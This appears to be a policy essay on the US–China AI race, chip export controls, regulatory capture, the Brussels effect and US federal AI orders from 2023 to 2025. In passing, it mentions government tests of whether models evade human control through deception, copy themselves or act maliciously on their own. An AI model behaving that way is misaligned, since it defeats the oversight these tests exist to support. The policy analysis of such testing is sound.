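The terms of a control help show what it does. The 25 percent payment to the government can't make anyone safer, because it doesn't make a chip any less useful for a cyberattack. Checking who will use the chips, and for what, could reduce the danger. The January 2026 rule had both security and supply requirements, so a single licence can serve more than one purpose.

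Smuggling weakens the controls for either purpose. Huang admitted to the senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and Huang said he had not believed that it was diverting chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A sale to a third country can win market share and still shorten the lead if the chips end up in China. Amodei wants tighter controls and supports three bills on the subject: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

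### Pacing and the charge of regulatory capture

Employees of the AI companies asked for slower development before Amodei did. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An international effort could avoid the ceiling Amodei later described, because a limit that also applies to China doesn't use up the American lead.

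OpenAI argued in early September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people take the stakes seriously, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Amodei published his first pacing essay three days after that report. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported him. Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

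But they had agreed on a direction, and Hassabis said the details needed "working through". In November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that their proposal included no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's own proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

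Sacks accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. In November he argued that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb but small companies could not.

Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. But the damage depends on who has to pay. Sacks was worried about the many small custom models that businesses use, while Amodei's proposals are for frontier models. A law with a narrow definition of "frontier" would avoid most of this problem, but it would also miss some of the danger, because people can download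 smaller models and remove their safeguards.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leader may well benefit from rules that stop others from catching up. But some of Amodei's requests don't fit this explanation. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic might still accept stricter state laws and the risk of lawsuits if it expected them to hurt its competitors more.

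Whether Sacks is right about regulatory capture does not depend on whether the United States has a foreign rival or on how close China is to taking the lead.

### Whether anyone spends the lead, and how China responds

A safety margin is useless if the leader never uses it. American companies have been ahead for years and have spent most of that time building faster. Amodei himself says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026. He argues that researchers could have learned little about alignment from pausing to study the models of 2023, which were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. On this account, a lead is more useful if a country saves it until the models are dangerous enough to study.

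That is a reasonable answer, but a country can't save its lead for later. The gap between American and Chinese systems shrank quickly in the figures Abiri cites, and a country that waits for the best moment to slow down may have lost its lead by then. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next one, but both decisions were voluntary, came after the incidents had frightened people, and lasted weeks.

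Pursuing a lead may also use up time that it was supposed to provide. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues more forcefully that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race as well. At the national level, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese leaders might spend more on AI, build their own chip industry faster and give less attention to safety.

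Supporters of export controls can reply that a government needs chips as well as determination. China already wants the best chips, so the controls may greatly reduce its ability to act without adding much to its motivation. A wider gap might also make racing less tempting, as it does in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The case for chip controls depends heavily on how soon AI becomes decisive. If that happens within two or three years, China has little time to replace the chips it can't buy, and the controls could protect the US lead when it matters most. If it takes fifteen years, China may have built its own supply. In that case, the United States would have given up the sales and lost much of its bargaining power, and Huang's case for selling would look much better.

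Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other national strength, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei's answer is the outside testing, the waiting period and the power to stop training. Bessent has mainly offered liability. That can make companies more careful in advance, but only up to a point, because no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

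## The view that rivalry over standards can raise them

Bessent and Amodei both expect the country with the best AI to have the most say over global rules. Some legal scholars think a country can get that influence from a strict law and a large market instead. If they are right, governments that compete to set the world's standards have a reason to write more rules, and competitive language could lead to stronger controls on AI.

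### How a strict rule spreads

Car exhaust is the standard example. From the 1960s, federal law let California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and from 1977 other states could adopt California's limits. Carmakers could not afford to give up the California market. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). A company that has to make a cleaner version for one large market often finds it cheaper to sell that version everywhere.

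*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) applied the idea to the European Union. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) describes two stages. First, foreign companies follow the EU rule for all their customers, which is the de facto effect. After the EU tightened its rules on chemicals, for example, Dow Chemical announced that everything it made would comply, including what it sold outside Europe. Second, having already paid to comply, these companies lobby their own governments to impose the same rule on competitors that sell only at home, which is the de jure effect.

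The second stage often doesn't happen. The EU doesn't need other governments to agree with it, and Bradford thinks the effect is "more about one jurisdiction's ability to override others" than about an upward race. She also thinks the EU exported its rules largely by accident, while trying to build a single market at home. So her theory explains how strict rules spread, but gives rivalry only a small role in creating them. Rivalry may help keep them in place, though. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she said the effect eases European companies' worries about their competitiveness, which wins support for further regulation.

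Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, gives rivalry a larger role. She argues that a country that wants to lead in AI needs people to trust the technology enough to use it, and that rules can supply some of that trust. The first country to regulate may also gain an advantage. Suppose country A acts first and its companies learn to comply. Companies in country B that export to A must comply too, so they ask B's government for similar rules so that their domestic competitors face the same burden. B copies A's law, and its remaining companies have to catch up with A's.

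The lobbying step is doubtful for frontier models. Exporters want the foreign rule at home only if competitors who don't export are undercutting them. The leading American developers all sell in Europe, so an American copy of the EU's law would burden few of their important competitors. They would gain more by persuading the EU to weaken its law.

Smuha wrote when most governments had published only voluntary ethics guidelines, and she found little sign yet of a race to the bottom. She also described China and the United States fighting for leadership of an international technical committee on AI standards. Each thought that even a voluntary standard could help its companies. A government can win this kind of competition over standards with a lax standard that suits its industry.

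### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford's theory requires all five of its conditions to hold. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied them to the EU's draft AI Act. They tentatively forecast that parts of it would spread, especially the rules for "high-risk" products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought frontier models (then usually called foundation models) might be affected too, but this was a smaller part of their forecast.

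The first condition is a large market. EU rules on recycling cars changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did but had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars there. The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off consumers, and few AI developers would give them up for good. But Bradford adds that a market has less power over a seller who can sell elsewhere. A developer that is short of computing power can easily do that by using the same chips to serve customers in other countries.

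Regulatory capacity, the second condition, means the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU has an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reports that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of annual turnover. But he expects fines only after a long exchange in which the company can respond and fix the problem.

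Third, the government has to want strict rules, because companies follow the strictest regulator's rules everywhere. Competitive framing can do the most damage to the theory here, because a government that regulates in order to lead may stop when it starts to worry about falling behind. Crum describes the European Commission considering a pause in carrying out the AI Act, under pressure from the US government and from European companies and politicians.

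The fourth condition is that whatever the government regulates can't move away. Consumers mostly meet this condition, but capital can leave. After the United States tightened its corporate accounting rules in 2002, scholars disagreed about whether the law raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges. Rules about selling a model to Europeans meet the condition, but rules about training a model in Europe don't, because developers can train elsewhere, as most frontier developers already do.

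The last condition, and the hardest to judge for AI, is that companies can't cheaply make different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and it can be legal, technical or economic. In a legal example, the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had approved the deal, but two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Cars, the original example of the California effect, are fairly divisible. Bradford notes that carmakers now use different technologies to meet different emission standards.

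If a rule affects a frontier model's training data, a developer that wants a different version for other markets may have to train a second model, at enormous cost. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking". Test results are also hard to confine to one market. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model can do so in every country.

Release is much easier to divide by region, because a developer can withhold a model from one of them. *Competition in AI Regulation* (Howell, 2024) reports that Meta held its AI assistant back from Europe because of data protection law, and that Apple responded similarly. Meta later released a limited version in Europe, in March 2025. The result can be different for a physical product. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold point out that Apple switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

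Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day outside Europe and $3 million a day inside it, and EU law requires a test that costs $20 million and takes 30 days. If the developer waits for the result before releasing the model anywhere, it gives up $300 million of sales outside Europe, so it has reason to release the model there at once. It will still pay for the test, because a week of European sales covers the cost, but the model will already be in use across most of the world when the result arrives.

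The EU could close this gap by admitting only models that passed the test before their first release anywhere. A developer that refused would lose about $1 billion of European sales in a year, so it would be better off waiting the 30 days. The EU tried something similar when it required airlines to buy emission permits for the whole of any flight that landed in Europe, although only nine percent of the emissions from a flight between San Francisco and London occur in EU airspace. Bradford gives this as an example of a rule that companies can't divide. But the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from other continents after foreign governments objected, which shows that it can back down even when it has enough market power to make companies comply.

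### When standards rose and when they fell

The best-known argument over whether competition between governments makes their rules worse is about American company law. Companies can incorporate in Delaware without moving any offices there, and the state earns a lot of money from those that incorporate. William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders, and that other states then did the same. He wanted federal minimum standards.

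Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could cheat them. Managers who chose bad law would find it harder to raise money, and a buyer could take over the company and replace them. On this account, competition pushes states to improve their law. Roberta Romano tested the argument in 1985 by looking at share prices around the time companies reincorporated, mostly in Delaware. On average the prices rose, contrary to what Cary's theory predicts. Scholars still disagree about how good Delaware's law is. Magnuson, in *The Race to the Middle*, argues instead that states tend to settle on mainstream rules, partly because companies want rules they already know and partly because unusual rules make federal intervention more likely.

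Even if Winter was right, his argument doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk. It relies on bad law harming investors, who can protect themselves by paying less for shares. A badly tested AI model endangers people who own no shares in its developer and may never have used its products. Unless courts can make the developer pay for the harm, its share price won't reflect those people's losses.

Pollution regulation is a better place to measure races, because federal law sets many of the standards while the states do much of the enforcement. If states are racing to the bottom, a state should relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer, but not tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in state enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states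 they competed with for investment, but they tightened enforcement as well as relaxed it.

Other researchers got conflicting results, which Konisky reviewed in a conference paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007). Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet measured what manufacturers spent on reducing pollution and found that states followed stricter competitors and ignored laxer ones. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the opposite for surface mining, where states adjusted their enforcement only when it was stricter than their competitors'. Konisky examined whether states with small or slow-growing economies, mobile capital or polluting industries were vulnerable to a race that the averages did not show. Only the size of the economy seemed to matter, and the evidence for that was modest.

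Newer evidence favours the pessimists. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped spread laws that forbid state agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, studied 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and did find the lopsided pattern, which for mining was stronger under Republican presidents. Konisky's earlier work had been one of the main reasons to doubt the theory, so his change of conclusion carries some weight.

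These studies examine enforcement, and a researcher who read only the federal statutes would have missed the race. A researcher who read only the written rules on AI could miss a similar race, as the American testing centre has already changed more than its written duties have.

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking. They argue that a regulatory race needs companies that move across borders because of differences in rules, and governments that set their rules to influence those moves. They found both "only in rare circumstances". This is reassuring about companies relocating, but American officials are afraid that a Chinese company will overtake OpenAI, not that OpenAI will move to Shenzhen. That fear could lead a government to weaken its rules even if no company ever moved.

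Data protection is the best example for those who think rivalry can raise standards. Crum credits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with inspiring California's privacy law of 2018 and Brazil's of 2020, and says that Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global markets. Foreign governments had a commercial reason to follow, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. The law spread abroad, but Lancieri and colleagues think that technology companies captured the privacy regulator in Ireland, where several large ones have their European headquarters, and blocked enforcement there.

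Much of this variation comes from the difference between rules about a product and rules about how companies make it. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust, and the car has to pass no matter where it was built. But nobody can tell from a lump of coal whether the mining company restored the land, so a state that relaxes its mining rules doesn't lose customers for its coal.

| Field | What the rules cover | How companies can respond | What happened |
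|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals sold in the EU | The product | Make one version for every market | Some companies adopted EU standards worldwide |
| Personal data | A service and the handling of data behind it | Use one policy everywhere | Other countries copied the law, but enforcement lagged in Ireland |
| Mining and air pollution in US states | The production site | Invest in a laxer state | Enforcement moved towards that of laxer competitors |
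| US company law | Relations between managers and shareholders | Reincorporate on paper | Scholars disagree |
| Working conditions | The production site | Follow different rules in each country | EU rules mostly stayed in the EU |

The line between the two kinds of rule isn't perfectly sharp. Bradford disputes the older view that the California effect rarely extends to production. American farmers who want to sell to Europe have to keep genetically modified crops apart from others in the field, in storage and in transport. Some find this so troublesome that they grow only varieties the EU has approved. But the EU can enforce this separation because it can inspect what arrives. A regulator has much less power over a practice that leaves no trace in the product.

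### Which kind of rule pre-release testing is

Pre-release testing requirements mostly regulate the product. Testers examine the model itself, and a government can make a satisfactory result a condition of sale. If a developer has to write a detailed risk assessment for Europe, it can use that assessment in other countries too. A market with strict rules could plausibly spread test methods and documentation this way, even if it couldn't make developers wait for the results before releasing a model elsewhere.

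Many other catastrophic-risk controls are production rules. They include protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft, limiting what the developer's own staff may use the model for, making the company wait before a new model helps build the next one, and stopping a training run. A model can cause harm before anyone sells it, as the incidents of 2026 showed. A government that controls only access to its market can require documentation of these controls, but it would have trouble sending inspectors into a laboratory on another continent.

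The countries where developers train their AI models, mainly the United States and China, can regulate production directly. California, which has its own law on frontier models, is home to most of the leading American developers, so it has more power over production than the EU does. California may also be easier to threaten, because a company can move its headquarters more easily than it can give up all its customers there.

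Treating a dangerous model as an ordinary product is also a problem because the model's harms can cross borders. If the EU bans a toy because children choke on it, European children are safer even if the company keeps selling it elsewhere. But if a developer withholds a model from Europe to avoid a test, someone in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital. Lancieri and colleagues write that a company's withdrawal from a market protects the country's citizens but reduces their access to new technology. For catastrophic misuse, the citizens could lose that access without gaining much protection.

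Smuha lists five conditions for regulatory competition to produce good rules, one of which is that a country's rules do little harm to people elsewhere. She doubts that AI would meet all five, and gives cyberattacks abroad as an example of harm that a government might have little reason to prevent. Controls on catastrophic risk fail the condition about harm elsewhere almost by definition.

### Learning, evasion and the case for several regimes

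Crum thinks the idea of a battle between regulators is misleading. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin about jurisdictions that face a common problem and don't know what works. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems to succeed. Their rules may converge over time, but no single jurisdiction sets them for everybody.

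Crum sees signs of this in the AI Act, which consists largely of procedures and leaves many of the detailed standards for later, so other countries can hardly copy them yet. He also expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the internet platform market, because customers can switch models and suppliers can adapt their products to each country.

His point about the market fits AI applications better than frontier models. Thousands of companies can build a hiring tool, but only a few can train one of the most capable models, and Crum says that the Brussels effect was easier to achieve when a few big companies dominated the market. His account of learning also applies less well to catastrophic risk. Governments can learn from one another's mistakes about loan applications because such mistakes are frequent and survivable, but they would have to learn about catastrophic risk mainly from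 tests and near misses. That requires more openness than the White House has shown with its testing framework.

Lancieri and colleagues are more suspicious of both governments and companies. They describe regulation as a game with several moves, of which passing a strict law is only the first. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that dislikes the result can leave the market. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri and colleagues argue that governments face a trade-off. If governments tolerate evasion, companies will exploit differences between countries, but if governments insist on their own rules, companies may have to build separate products for each country.

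They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries insist on their own rules in the areas they care about most, such as computing infrastructure or training data, and cooperate elsewhere. They also warn that countries could converge on weak rules because companies have successfully lobbied all of them. Their example of partial capture is the influence of Mistral, a French AI developer, on EU regulation. The EU wants both to write the world's AI rules and to have AI companies that can compete with American ones. When those aims conflict, a European company can ask for weaker rules in the name of competitiveness.

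Howell thinks the "worst possible outcome" would be for the world to converge quickly on a single set of AI rules. Nobody yet knows which rules work, and competition between regimes can help show which do. She cites broadband, where she says strict EU rules on sharing networks led to less and later investment than in the United States. Smuha also takes this argument seriously. If every country adopts the same mistaken rule, it does harm everywhere and nobody has a better one to compare it with. Countries also need different things from AI, and a rule designed for rich countries may work badly in poor ones.

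This is a good argument for variety in rules on hiring software or consumer chatbots. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk, where the country with the loosest rule can endanger all the others. Smuha adds that experimenting makes sense only if there is time for it and the consequences of getting a rule wrong aren't too severe. But even for frontier models, countries could agree on a minimum, such as testing before release, and still compete to find the best tests.

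### Where the views disagree about facts

People who hold these views disagree partly about values, such as how much an American victory is worth. But they also disagree about four questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. **Did the content of AI rules change as competitive language spread?** Abiri expects governments to have dropped controls. Smuha's argument predicts more rules, at least where governments think that trust will help their companies.
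2. **If the content changed, did the language cause it?** Boine thinks that it did, through stories about China. A sceptic would credit lobbying, an alarming incident or a new president instead.
3. **Do safety controls cost a country its position?** Bessent and Amodei both think they can, though Amodei would accept a delay shorter than the lead. Abiri doubts that the cost is large, and Smuha thinks that good rules can even help.
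4. **Does winning a standards contest spread safety rules?** Bradford's theory predicts that it can, under her five conditions. Huang's kind of victory, in market share, could happen without any safety rule at all. The most useful evidence would be a developer that changed how it tests or releases a model worldwide because one jurisdiction required it.

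## What US federal orders and plans contained from 2023 to 2025

US federal policy is the easiest place to study whether the content of AI rules changed as competitive language spread. Joe Biden and Donald Trump issued five major texts in 21 months: Executive Order 14110 (October 2023), a national security memorandum (October 2024), Executive Order 14179 (January 2025) and, on the same day in July 2025, the AI Action Plan and an order on exporting American AI. Over that time, the stated goal changed from safe and responsible AI to "global AI dominance".

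The content of the five texts also changed. The only compulsory safety duty that any of them placed on AI developers disappeared, while voluntary testing remained and export promotion grew. But the duty disappeared when the president changed, so comparisons between texts by the same president are more useful. Those comparisons give less support to the idea that race language displaces safety testing.

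### Sorting the five texts

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) runs AGORA, an archive that labels AI policy texts by theme. AGORA lists 9 risk factors and 22 governance strategies for the 2023 order, and 9 and 25 for the 2024 memorandum, so the two are almost identical by this measure. The Action Plan has 14 strategies and no listed risk factors, although it discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons. AGORA is still labelling the export order, and its editors haven't finished checking the other labels. A label also shows only that a theme appears somewhere in a text, so a compulsory report and a suggestion to hold a meeting can get the same label.

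The table uses the five categories and the sorting rule introduced earlier, and its last row shows who had to obey each document. It gives no totals because longer documents would score higher on almost everything. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, while Order 14179 takes up less than two.

| | Order 14110 (Oct 2023) | Memorandum (Oct 2024) | Order 14179 (Jan 2025) | Action Plan (July 2025) | Export order (July 2025) |
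|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated purpose** | Govern AI "safely and responsibly" | Lead in safe AI, use it for national security, shape international rules | "Sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | Win a "race to achieve global dominance" | Spread American AI and reduce dependence on adversaries' AI |
| **Catastrophic-risk controls** | Reports on large training runs, security and test results | Voluntary testing before release; classified cyber and nuclear tests | None | Evaluation of frontier models with their developers; screening of DNA orders | None, though exporters must include cybersecurity measures |
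| **Other protective rules** | Discrimination, privacy, consumers, workers | Rights and privacy in government use of AI | None | Guidance on deepfake evidence | None |
| **Industrial policy** | Skills, research, help for small developers | Skilled migration, computing, public investment | An instruction to write the Action Plan | Power, data centres, chips, training, exports | Loans, guarantees, equity and insurance for exporters |
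| **Measures to hold back rivals** | Proposed reports on foreign users of American cloud computing | Counterintelligence; scrutiny of foreign investment | None | Tighter export controls | Exporters must obey existing controls |
| **Removal of rules** | None of note | Faster permits and visas | Review and removal of actions under Order 14110 | Review of federal rules; pressure on states; faster permits | Work against foreign rules that hinder American sales |
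| **Who had to obey** | Agencies, large developers and owners of large computing clusters | Agencies | Agencies | Nobody directly | Agencies, and companies that apply for support |

### The 2023 duty to report

Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. It defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, such as by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

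Companies can't test a model's abilities before they train it, so Biden also set a threshold they could check in advance. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

A company covered by the order had to report:

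- its current and planned training activities, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a reportable model, in just under 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 29 days. Officials would therefore have known who could train a reportable model within a month, even if the owner had announced no plans to do so.

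This mainly required companies to give the government information. Biden set no standard that a model had to meet and gave Commerce no power to delay or stop a release. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to describe only the relevant tests they had conducted, so a company that had done few tests would have had little to report.

Still, besides weapons and cyberattacks, the tests on that list also included whether a model could copy itself or spread. The Biden administration was trying to keep China from reaching AGI first, so this counts against the idea that thinking in terms of a race leads governments to drop only the safeguards against loss of control.

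Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He justified them as a way to ensure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for defence. He also used emergency powers over foreign transactions to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The strictest safety measure in the five texts therefore depended on treating AI as a national security matter, which gave the government a power over developers that it might otherwise have lacked.

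Congress had not written the reporting duty into law, though, so a new president could end it without congressional approval.

### Race language and testing under Biden

Biden used competitive language from the start, writing in his 2023 order that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But he defined leadership broadly, to include developing safeguards and persuading other countries to adopt them. He promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". This approach is close to the lawmaking contest, in which countries compete to set the rules for AI.

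The Commerce Department made a similar argument in its May 2024 strategy for the new AI Safety Institute. "Safety fosters innovation", the department said, and it wanted the rules for AI to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust".

In October, Biden (2024) warned more urgently, in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He wrote that American companies had a head start but might soon be unable to match competitors' research spending without government help. He made bringing skilled foreign AI workers to the United States a national security priority, and told officials to speed up permits for data centres and power supplies. According to Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI*, the memorandum also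 made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority".

The same text set out Biden's plans for testing in more detail. Within 180 days, the AI Safety Institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if their developers agreed. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They would also check whether it could carry out malicious behaviour on its own or automate the development of other models that could. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. The Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it.

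Biden presented some of this work in competitive terms, writing that building the means to test AI was essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". So between 2023 and 2024, under the same president, competitive language and plans for safety testing both grew.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 2023 order commissioned the memorandum specifically to deal with national security, and a text written largely for defence and intelligence agencies will naturally cover adversaries more and consumers less. Second, the memorandum's requests to developers were all voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) called for the government to move to "compulsory requirements for safe AI". Biden kept the 2023 reporting duty but did not add to it.

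The testing plans were also vulnerable to the election, because every deadline for the new tests fell after 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office.

### The revocation and the order that followed

Trump revoked the 2023 order on the first day of his second term, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders on many subjects, according to the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The revocation ended AI developers' reporting duty.

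The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could try to bring the reports back, but Commerce no longer had the instruction on which the reporting duty rested. Three days later, in Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump told officials to review every action taken under Biden's order. They were to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The review also covered Biden's memorandum, because he had issued it to fulfil an instruction in the 2023 order.

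Order 14179 has no safety provisions. It gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan and 60 days to revise two White House memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

Abiri cites this order as an example of a president treating safeguards as a threat to technological leadership. Its use of the word "dominance" supports that reading. But the order doesn't mention China or any other rival, and one of Trump's main complaints was about "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems. Worry about losing a race doesn't, by itself, obviously explain why that complaint appears near the top.

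### What survived in the Action Plan

The Action Plan is full of race language. In the preface, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", Computer Weekly reported. The introduction compares AI to the space race and ends by calling the plan a "roadmap to victory", according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an edition with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

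The copy in AGORA lists 103 recommended actions. By the table's sorting rule, five are catastrophic-risk controls, one of which appears twice in identical words. A broader count would add three actions on interpretability and control, three on incident response and three on cyber threats to critical infrastructure, for a total of 14. About a dozen actions remove or loosen rules, and seven tighten export controls or other protections for American technology. Most of the rest are industrial policy, such as training electricians or opening federal land to data centres.

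These numbers don't measure how important each action is. The plan's first recommendation on frontier models is for the government's testing centre to work with developers to evaluate their systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan's reason is competitive: America leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

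If safety tests reveal what an enemy will soon be able to do, the government can use the results to prepare its defences, whether or not China runs tests of its own. This gives officials a reason to support testing even though critics of race language expect them to see it as a handicap. The reason is strongest for tests related to weapons and cyberattacks, and weaker for tests of whether an American company can control its own model.

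The plan's firmest control is the DNA screening requirement for federally funded research institutions. The plan calls for the government to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also calls for DNA suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, so that someone turned away by one company couldn't order from another. These measures would make it harder to use an AI model's advice to make a pathogen, but they place no duty on the model's developer.

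To address loss of control, the plan relies on research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, would lead a programme on interpretability and methods of controlling AI. Academics would also test AI systems for weaknesses in a government-organised hackathon. The plan's section on incidents is mostly about preparing response teams and updating official playbooks. Agencies would "encourage" companies to share information about vulnerabilities, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report on their training and tests before anything had gone wrong.

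In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, praised the section on frontier models as one of the plan's best, but added that the plan's value would depend on how the president and agencies carried it out. The plan's recommendations, including the deregulatory ones, are not binding. The plan said that Biden's 2023 order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is mainly a complaint about rules that might have followed the order, which itself asked frontier developers for information.

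### The export order

Trump gave one part of the plan legal force immediately. The Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) gave Commerce 90 days to set up a programme for groups of companies that sell complete AI "stacks" abroad, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A group must name its target countries, say who will own and run the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. If officials choose its proposal, it can receive government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

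Trump said in the order that he wanted other countries to adopt American "governance models" as well as American technology. To receive support such as loans, companies must comply with export controls and describe how they will keep their systems secure, but the conditions do not include evaluation for dangerous abilities. The State Department must help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation and look for foreign rules that make American products less competitive. If officials had wanted exports to spread safety practices, as some supporters of American leadership hope, they could have made pre-release testing a condition of the loans.

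Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they emphasised different kinds of competition. In the CNAS edition, Janet Egan points out that Biden's approach relied heavily on controlling exports of advanced chips, while Trump's promotes American technology overseas. Her colleague Vivek Chilukuri warns that publicly calling for "dominance" may make foreign governments more reluctant to buy American technology, because they already worry about depending on American cloud companies. If so, race language would hinder Trump's effort to promote that technology abroad.

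### From safety institute to standards centre

The AI Safety Institute stayed open through the change of president. Under Biden it covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The 2024 memorandum made it the main government contact for AI developers. The institute's voluntary tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, discrimination, privacy and free expression.

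In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the department's statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He evidently saw security language as an excuse for regulation, whereas critics of the AI race usually describe it as an excuse for deregulation. He still kept national security as the centre's reason for testing commercial models.

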